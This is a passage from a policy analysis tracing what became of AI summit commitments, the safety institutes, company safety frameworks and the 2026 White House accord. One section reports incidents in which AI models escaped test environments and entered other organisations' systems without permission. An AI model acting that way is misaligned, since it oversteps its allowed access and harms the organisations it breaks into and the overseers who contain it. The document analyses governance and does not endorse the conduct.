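Being ready was not enough to get a proposal into the Paris statement when the host had other priorities. The scientific report was complete, had the backing of 30 countries and came out before the summit, as the ministers in Seoul had requested. The thresholds existed only as survey results, and the statement mentions neither them nor the report.

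The thresholds faced two obstacles, either of which could have been enough to stop them. The French government had little interest in them, and nobody had drafted any for the summit to adopt. A more sympathetic host could have set a new deadline or put somebody in charge of the work, but it could not have announced thresholds at the summit. The episode fits Kingdon's theory that proposals left for later tend to lapse, but it is weak evidence for the theory because the host's lack of interest would explain the same result.

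The prediction that summit texts change after changes of government fits the Paris summit less well. The agenda took shape before the British and American elections, under a French president who had been in office since 2017. His government had signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. The prediction holds only if a change of host counts as a change of government.

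## What happened to the commitments after the summits

The company safety frameworks, the safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report all survived the shift of attention at the Paris summit. By late 2026, the EU and California had built safety frameworks into their rules for AI developers, although the leading companies had weakened their promises to stop work on a dangerous model. The British and American institutes had both changed their names, and the American one had about an eighth of the British one's budget. The International AI Safety Report had published its second full edition, which the United States declined to support.

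### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul pledge have published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At most 11 had a finished one by the Paris deadline, because xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and released its final version that August.

METR lists six companies that published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung released a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither among the 12. Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories did, nor did Mistral, the only European one.

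The companies had also promised to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' pledges, reviewed the 16 original signatories just after the Paris summit and found that most had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which had both published documents.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had not published a framework 16 months after the deadline.

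### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, and they took the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions about them. Two researchers gave the first scores, from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others checked them. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

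Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop theirs. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. The gap was largest in governance, where a company can borrow ideas from banks, such as a chief risk officer or an internal audit.

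In the Seoul pledge, the companies had promised thresholds clear enough to show whether a model had crossed them. Yet all 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. Most also hedged their promise to pause. The median score was 6 per cent for measures against loss of control, which ministers in Seoul had described in detail.

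SaferAI was not always a neutral judge. Its researchers disclosed that three of them had co-written the paper that supplied the criteria, and that SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. They also graded only what companies had written, so a careless company with a detailed document would score higher than a careful company with a vague one.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey answers from five of the companies. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Mistral an F. The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, but the experts set the grades. A bigger problem is that the institute took its indicators for frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, so the similar rankings are weaker confirmation than they would be from two separate studies.

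### Two alleged breaches

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a full model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a six-page version three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter, which now has 63 parliamentarians as signatories (PauseAI, 2025, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*).

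The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent", according to TIME. They also objected that Google had not said whether the British institute was among the model's outside testers. Google later confirmed that the institute had received the model only after its release. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) reports that the signatories called on the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing, and to give a specific timeline for its safety reports.

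Google denied breaking its promises and said that a more detailed technical report would follow, according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. The pledge's wording partly supported Google's defence. Signatories had promised to assess risks before deployment and to be open about the results, but had set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The promise to explain how outsiders took part also included the words "if at all". But a safety report published weeks after a release cannot help anyone who wants to question the release beforehand. The British and South Korean governments had not appointed anyone to settle such disputes, so this one ended without a ruling.

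The evidence against xAI is more specific. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also report that the model's scores on tests of hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in xAI's February draft. The next month, xAI published its final framework without those thresholds. The draft was not yet company policy, so xAI may not have broken its own rule, but outsiders could no longer use those thresholds to judge the model.

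### Who loosened and who tightened

The five signatories in the table are the ones whose later revisions the two groups of graders examined most closely.

| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Looser | Tighter or more detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | Dropped its promise to pause regardless of competitors | Added outside reviews of its risk reports and dated safety goals |
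| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | May adjust safeguards if competitors do less | Added costly monitoring in 2026 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | Weakened its promise to pause | Explained in more detail how harm could occur |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Made thresholds vaguer and allowed comparison with competitors' risks | Added manipulation, misalignment and internal use |
| xAI | 16% | D | Changed "would" to "may" and dropped a promise of outside testing | None reported |

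Most of the changes strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its framework to cover models that might act against their developers' wishes. But it replaced a threshold that had referred to doubling the pace of AI progress with a vaguer phrase about "substantially accelerating" progress, and it replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function".

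The common element is competition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some made a pause depend on what their competitors do. If each company measures its risk against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. The companies can reasonably reply that a cautious developer that stops alone may leave the field to reckless ones, but the Seoul pledge made no exception for that.

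The pledge let companies change their approach if they published their reasons. By that test, Anthropic's change was easier to defend than smaller changes at other companies, because the company explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral pause. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording at xAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's policy also shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, and within about two months of Stelling and colleagues' study, Anthropic had replaced the version they graded. The company now sets itself goals with deadlines. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that would do as well as the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic, which judged the result itself, reported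 meeting this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after one of its models came close to the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). New monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A company that accepts that overhead is taking the risk seriously, but rewriting a rule just as a model approaches it makes the rule harder to enforce.

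In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause. The announcement was narrower than the Seoul pledge because it covered general release but not development. Still, it shows the risk of inferring a company's behaviour from its documents.

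### From a pledge to a legal duty

Two sets of rules now require something close to what the companies promised in Seoul. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own.

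Most of the leading Western companies have signed the EU code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral could comply with the code and still break the promise it made in Seoul to publish one.

The American states have also added deadlines that the pledge lacked. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's. In November 2026, California proposed going much further, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

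Legal requirements probably did more to keep the frameworks in use after 2025 than the summits, which set no second deadline for them. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies had updated and expanded their frameworks as the European and American compliance dates approached. It is less clear that lawmakers got the idea from the Seoul summit, because Anthropic had published its policy eight months earlier and legislators could have copied the companies directly. The Seoul pledge may still have helped by making it harder for a company to claim that asking for a framework was unreasonable.

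Turning a promise into law can also make the promise weaker. If California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. In December 2025, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" that covers its duties under the new laws, and kept its older voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

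Officials also have to decide what the laws mean in practice. When Stelling and colleagues wrote, it was still unclear what would count as a violation of California's law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### What companies would have done without a summit

Auditors can compare a company's conduct with its promise, but the summit's effect is the difference between that conduct and what the company would have done without the summit. Nobody has measured this difference, and the available comparisons are poor.

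The best evidence that the summits mattered is timing. Several companies published their frameworks in or just before the week of the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline influenced them. The deadline may only have made them publish sooner, since the EU and California would soon have required many of them to write a framework anyway. The summits more likely had a lasting effect on smaller or less exposed companies such as Naver and G42, which had no detailed policy before Seoul.

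Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the pledge and have not published a framework, but neither have the three Chinese companies that signed. Comparing these non-signers with signers therefore gives little evidence that the pledge led companies to publish. A company's home country, with its laws and customers, predicts publication better than its signature does.

Companies' record on earlier pledges to the US government suggests another explanation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges made in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places with at least 66 per cent each. The other ten averaged about 41 per cent. The forum publishes technical advice that helps its members keep such promises, including the Seoul ones. The forum may have improved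 its members' performance, or the companies that joined may have already cared most about safety.

There is also little public information about what happens inside a company. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had put most of its framework into practice, but the institute could not check this. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its own staff had used the model widely. A powerful model could already cause harm at that stage. To find out what the pledge changed, a researcher would need to know when each company began drafting its framework, who asked for it and whether the framework ever delayed a release.

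### The institutes after their new names

Britain and the United States founded their institutes in November 2023, and other governments followed over the next two years.

| Government | Start | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Roughly $80 million a year |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
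| European Union | May 2024 | Power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | At least 30 staff planned |
| France | January 2025 | Not reported |
| Australia | November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

The growth in AI safety institutes was less dramatic than a list of their names suggests. Singapore gave the title to a research centre it had opened in 2022, and Kenya joined the international network without announcing any details of an institute. France, however, set up a body for AI evaluation and security ten days before it hosted a summit that reduced safety to a minor topic. A government's summit agenda therefore does not always show what it is willing to fund at home.

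The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Observers took this as a sign that the institute would not work on issues such as biased algorithms or freedom of speech. But the government had already left bias and misinformation out of the scope of the Bletchley summit, and the taskforce that became the institute had concentrated on severe risks from frontier models. The new name described this existing work at least as well as the old one. The institute also kept a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart and took on coordinating the international network.

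The American institute has changed more. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. His department wanted the centre to evaluate models and also to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. In October 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI.

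The American centre's name has changed, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its annual budget in November 2026 as $10 million, the same amount it received in March 2024 under President Biden. Biden's officials had asked for more, but Congress refused. The change of government therefore doesn't explain the centre's lack of money, which began before Trump took office.

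The centre has since lost two directors and become less open. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, so outsiders can no longer judge any testing it may still be doing. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

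Officials at the centre have also begun reporting informally to the White House, according to ABC News, which cited two former officials. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Critics fear that political staff will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, has also asked the government to give the centre more support.

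The British and American institutes survived for different reasons. The British one had a large team, money and a purpose that Labour shared with the Conservatives. The American one cost little, and the new administration could use it to set technical standards that favoured American companies. The EU's AI Office is the best protected of the three because the AI Act gives it legal duties. It can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them, while companies that work with the British and American bodies do so largely by choice.

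The international network continued after the Paris statement left it out. In July 2025, its members ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents, focusing on cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. That December, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They removed "safety" from the name but kept the task the leaders in Seoul had given them, to work together on the science of testing.

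### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley as a single report to inform a later summit. Yoshua Bengio's team released an interim version in May 2024, and the first full edition, by 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025. The full edition groups the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as dependence on a few suppliers.

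The report also described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before the evidence of a risk is clear, they may choose a measure that is ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, they may act too late. The report was useful to governments that disagreed about regulation because it explained this choice without recommending either option.

After the Paris summit, the team published a shorter update in October 2025 on models that reason through a problem in steps, with new evidence on how hard advanced systems are to monitor and control. It published the second full edition on 3 February 2026, 13 days before the New Delhi summit.

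The summit calendar gave the International AI Safety Report a recurring deadline and an audience, even though the hosts in Paris and New Delhi left it out of their declarations. The report also had a permanent chair and a British government department to publish the first edition, so it did not depend on each new host to restart the work. Researchers cited it too. Stelling and colleagues, for example, cited the October update when they described how fast AI was advancing. The report's influence on policy is harder to find, since governments rarely say which reports affected their decisions.

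The United States withheld its support from the second edition of the report but could not stop its publication, because independent academics write the report and governments don't have to approve the text. Under the climate-style panel that Sunak first proposed, American officials could have delayed the report or weakened its findings.

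## Comparisons with New Delhi, other summit series and agreements outside summits

Because the Paris summit had one host, it is hard to separate the French government's preferences from its fear of falling behind in AI. India's summit a year later provides another case. The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 were an earlier voluntary series that also began with one leader's interest. Governments also made several AI agreements outside the summits in 2026. The most detailed came from the Trump administration, whose vice president had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

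### How India set its agenda

India, like France, built its summit from a domestic plan. Its IT ministry organised the New Delhi summit around three "sutras", or guiding principles (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups. The groups covered skills, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, access to computing power and data, and economic development. Several of them matched parts of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that the cabinet had approved in March 2024 and that already funded shared computing power, training and work on "safe and trusted AI".

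Safety was on the agenda in New Delhi, but it meant something different than it had at Bletchley. The Indian programme supported tools for detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and auditing algorithms. The working group's main product was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The Commons could help a developer check an application, but it had little to do with deciding when a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

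The best-known people calling for more action in New Delhi were the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI repeated his 2023 suggestion that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for urgent research into AI's threats. Governments had a nearly final declaration six days before the summit, so neither man could have changed it by speaking there.

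The companies made two promises of their own. They would publish anonymised information about how people use AI, to help governments study its effects on jobs and skills, and they would improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Both promises were close to existing work. Anthropic and OpenAI had published research in 2025 on how people used their models, and the international network of safety institutes had already run joint tests in several languages. As at Seoul, the proposals that succeeded were already developed and easy to carry out. Testing in more languages can make models safer, since safeguards that work in English may fail in Hindi, but the promise set no limit on what a company could release.

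### What New Delhi adds to the evidence from Paris

France had Mistral AI to protect from strict rules, but safety lost even more ground in the summit text of India, which had no developer near the frontier. Safety can therefore lose ground even when the host has no leading AI company to protect. The broader fear of missing out could still be an explanation, because the Indian government badly wanted investment. During the summit week, two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, each announced plans to spend around $100 billion on AI infrastructure.

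In New Delhi, as in Paris, the text changed when the host changed, without a change of government in the host country, which is awkward for Kingdon's theory. Modi had been prime minister since 2014, and his government had signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement.

American influence is harder to rule out in New Delhi than in Paris. Trump returned to office too late to shape the French agenda, but he was president for nearly all of India's preparations. The United States did not sign the French text, but it signed India's, which does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The Indian government may never have wanted those words, or it may have left them out to get the American signature.

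### The plans for Geneva

The Swiss have put the word "safe" back into the official priorities, in the phrase "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Their emphasis has also shifted since November 2025, when S-GE's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), from the country's trade promotion agency, named human rights and fundamental rights as one focus. The two priorities the government announced nine months later mention neither, though the one on trustworthy use could include them.

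Several groups are trying to influence the details. The business association digitalswitzerland expects its AI Action Plan to be "instrumental" in shaping the agenda, and wants the summit to establish Switzerland as a centre for AI investment. *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), from ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, draws on a roundtable and 55 written submissions, 52 of them substantive. The foundation collected these views under the Chatham House rule, which lets people share what they heard but not identify who said it. This encourages frank advice, but will make it harder to trace who first promoted a successful proposal.

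There is still time to add a safety commitment to the Geneva summit. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes the summit's two priorities as open enough to accommodate new developments, and is inviting governments, businesses, researchers and civil society to the "Road to Geneva" consultations. According to the Swiss Federal Council, the summit aims to produce partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the event. Advocates of a safety commitment would therefore do well to bring a partner organisation and a budget, as well as proposed wording for the declaration.

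Researchers could also record the competing proposals for the Geneva summit now, along with their supporters and level of detail, and check in June 2027 which ones were included. They missed the chance to do this at the first four summits.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama promised an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and a summit to start it. He wanted to keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium away from terrorists. Leaders from 47 countries met in Washington in 2010, and summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Like the AI summits, these meetings had no founding treaty and relied on leaders' personal envoys and voluntary promises.

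At the first summit, many leaders brought a national pledge, which diplomats called a "house gift". Ukraine, for example, promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and the last shipment left in March 2012. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, counted 67 pledges by 30 countries at the first summit and judged that the countries had completed about 80 per cent of them by the second. This rate is high, but each country chose its own pledge, and some probably promised what they already planned to do. Similarly, some AI companies already had safety frameworks before they signed the Seoul pledge.

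From 2012, smaller groups of countries made joint pledges, known as "gift baskets", that went further than the text everyone signed. In 2014, 35 countries pledged to meet the aims of the IAEA's security recommendations and to accept outside reviews. The three countries that had hosted by then, the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, led the initiative. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join. The IAEA then circulated the pledge as one of its own documents, which any member could sign up to, and China and India did so in 2016. At Bletchley, a stronger proposal also went to a smaller group, in the leaders' session, but no international organisation kept the resulting statement on testing open for others to join.

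The organisers of the Nuclear Security Summits planned the end of the series. At the last summit, in 2016, governments adopted action plans for five existing bodies, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol, and about 40 countries formed a contact group of officials to keep meeting. Much of the work continued, but the political agreement behind it did not last. Russia had boycotted the 2016 summit. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, one of the five bodies, was co-chaired by the United States and Russia and suspended its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The IAEA's ministerial conference on nuclear security in 2024 ended without an agreed declaration.

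The 2012 nuclear security summit in Seoul is a useful comparison with Paris. A year after the Fukushima accident, the hosts added nuclear safety and radioactive sources to the agenda. Work on uranium and plutonium continued, so a wider agenda does not have to push out the original subject. But Obama was president throughout the nuclear series and hosted half the summits, while each AI summit had a different lead host and Sunak left office after the second.

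The nuclear summits also differ from the AI summits in more basic ways. Officials can weigh uranium, and a country that has given it up no longer has to guard it. There is no agreed measure of the danger from an AI model, and a company may release a more capable one a few months after the last. Governments own or license nuclear material, whereas private companies build frontier AI and expect to profit from it. The United States also paid for much of the removal work, which made the pledges cheaper for other countries. The IAEA had existed since 1957, so the nuclear summits could pass their unfinished work to an established body. The AI summits would have to choose between bodies with narrower membership, such as the OECD, and newer ones with few staff.

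### A design for a steadier series

Velasco and colleagues proposed continuing the AI summit series with more structure. Their memo compares ways of choosing hosts, staff, guests, topics and dates, using examples such as the G20 and the UN climate conferences.

One proposal would split the summits into two tracks, separating advanced AI from other topics. In the first, countries with significant AI capabilities would negotiate on the most capable systems, with leading companies taking part, perhaps as observers. The second would be open to more countries and cover AI in the public interest, on an agenda set by the host. With separate tracks, France could have held its sessions on jobs and culture without reducing the time for safety.

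The previous, current and next hosts would also form a "troika" and agree on a multi-year roadmap, much as three successive presidencies of the EU's Council share an 18-month programme. A small team would stay on from one summit to the next to track promises, and each host would add its own staff. The memo does not recommend a fully independent secretariat, which would cost more and might discourage leaders who want a summit of their own. Each host would still decide what its summit produced, so a determined host could ignore the roadmap.

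The memo draws on an expert workshop and is not academic research. Its authors weigh the advantages and drawbacks of each option but do not measure whether participants keep more of their commitments when a summit series has a troika or a secretariat. Some of them also work for interested parties. Google DeepMind employees helped write a proposal that would give leading developers a place in the main negotiations, and staff of the Future of Life Institute and the French Center for AI Safety helped write one that would keep safety as the main focus. The memo notes that its authors do not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

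Later events match parts of the memo's design. India worked with Switzerland on the preparations for Geneva, and the Swiss president said in New Delhi that he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). Three successive hosts were therefore in contact, and the last had two years' notice, as the memo recommended. There is no evidence that the governments were following the memo, and successive hosts had cooperated before. Under the memo's design, only members of the first track could have bid to host, and Switzerland is not among the 16 likely members. The Swiss offer suggests that a country can want to host a summit, and have the money to do so, without being a leading AI power.

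In *The AI Summit Series*, a separate article written before the Paris summit, Velasco suggested tying the agenda to the work of the safety institutes and setting up working groups that carry over between summits. She also argued that a meeting mainly for governments, like those of the G7 and G20, could never have produced the companies' pledge at Seoul, a claim that events in 2026 tested.

### Washington returns to safety

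In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government before releasing them to the public. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, would lead the evaluations.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and gave the National Security Agency the final say. President Biden's 2023 order had already required some developers to report their training and share test results, and the American institute had agreed on early access with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026)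 therefore overstates the change when it describes Trump's order as the first time the federal government had entered the development process before models reached the public.

The June order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before release. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised clients to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the leading companies accepted the framework at a White House meeting in early August, but that the government did not publish it. A month later, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to release it. The Bletchley statement on testing, by contrast,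 was public, though vague.

The next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that companies should establish:

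- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and it does not rule out later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

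The September text had no deadlines. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the administration's AI task force adopted a charter in October. It met the six companies in December, and each agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

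This follow-up is quicker than any the summits produced. No official was in charge of the Seoul ministers' promise on risk thresholds, and by the time it was due, the next host had other plans. The White House had a task force with a charter and could summon the same six companies again. However, the arrangement depends on one president's interest, and a successor could drop it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

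### The events that reopened the subject

Events in the problem stream can explain why policy changed between Vance's speech in Paris and the companies' signing of the accord. Trump was president at both times, so a change of government can't be the reason. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

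The accord's wording supports this explanation better than the timing alone does. It says that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which almost describes the incidents. Governments had few real cases of loss of control to cite when they warned about it at Bletchley, but by September 2026 three of the accord's signatories had provided some.

The incidents do not fully explain Washington's actions, since Meta's disclosure came in August and Anthropic's most recent one in September, after the June order. That order was largely about cyber threats, so the models' growing hacking ability is a likelier influence. In April, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Washington therefore seems to have responded first to what models could do for attackers, and later to what they had done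 by themselves.

The same government used very different language elsewhere. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September during the American presidency, opens with productivity, competitiveness and the revival of factories. The White House accord followed less than four weeks later. France had shown a similar contrast when it founded a safety body just before the Paris summit.

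### China and the United Nations

After a summit between the US and Chinese leaders in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a way to communicate about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. It is harder to hold a government to an oral promise than to even a weakly worded declaration.

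The United Nations has a more formal process. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and a scientific panel of 40 experts. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, eleven months before the AI summit in the same city. Military AI is outside the mandate. The dialogue can give governments not invited to Bletchley a regular place to speak, but with so many participants it is unlikely to produce a commitment as specific as the Seoul pledge.

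### Borrowed ideas and similar ideas

The month after the Swiss announced "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as their summit theme, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the White House that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". Companies and governments have paired the two words for years, so the overlap doesn't show that Huang was quoting the Swiss. Similar language shows that an idea is popular. To show that one agreement drew on another, a researcher needs a citation, distinctive shared wording, a person who worked on both, or an institution that brought the idea from one to the other.

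By that standard, few of the 2026 measures clearly descend from the summits.

| Idea | At the summits | In 2026 | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Bletchley testing statement | American testing agreements | Strong for the institute, weaker for the summit |
| Company safety rules | Seoul pledge | White House accord | The same companies, but a different design |
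| International scientific advice | Sunak's proposed panel and Bengio's report | UN scientific panel | Mainly a separate UN history |
| Human control | Warnings at Bletchley and Seoul | US–China talks | Earlier talks between the two countries |

The case for the summit's influence is strongest for testing. The institute that took charge of the evaluations in May 2026 dates from the week of the Bletchley summit, and it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The summit's contribution is less certain, because the Biden administration had already planned much of this at home. The National Security Agency's role in the June order also came from American security policy and had no equivalent in the Bletchley plan.

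All six companies in the accord had signed the Seoul pledge. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a name similar to Seoul's Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But the accord's four layers omit the main ideas from Seoul: risk thresholds, a published framework and a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The accord is firmer on outside checks, since a company could keep the Seoul pledge without involving any outsiders.

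Corporate finance is a more likely source for the design. Large American companies already check their accounts with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rules on these checks. This evidence is circumstantial, because it is not known who drafted the accord. The Seoul pledge may still have helped by getting AI companies used to making such promises, and their safety staff would have brought that experience to the negotiations.

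The other two ideas have clearer histories outside the summits. A UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in 2024, and member states took up both in the Global Digital Compact that September. The International AI Safety Report may have made a panel seem more practical, but the UN could have arrived at the idea without Bletchley. Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and in November 2024 they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks is closer to that agreement than to anything in a summit text.

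The White House accord weakens Velasco's claim that only a summit open to companies and civil society could have produced the Seoul pledge. One government obtained promises from six leading developers by inviting them to a meeting. But all six were American, while the Seoul pledge also had signatories from five other countries, including China. No agreement outside the series has yet brought together companies from so many countries.
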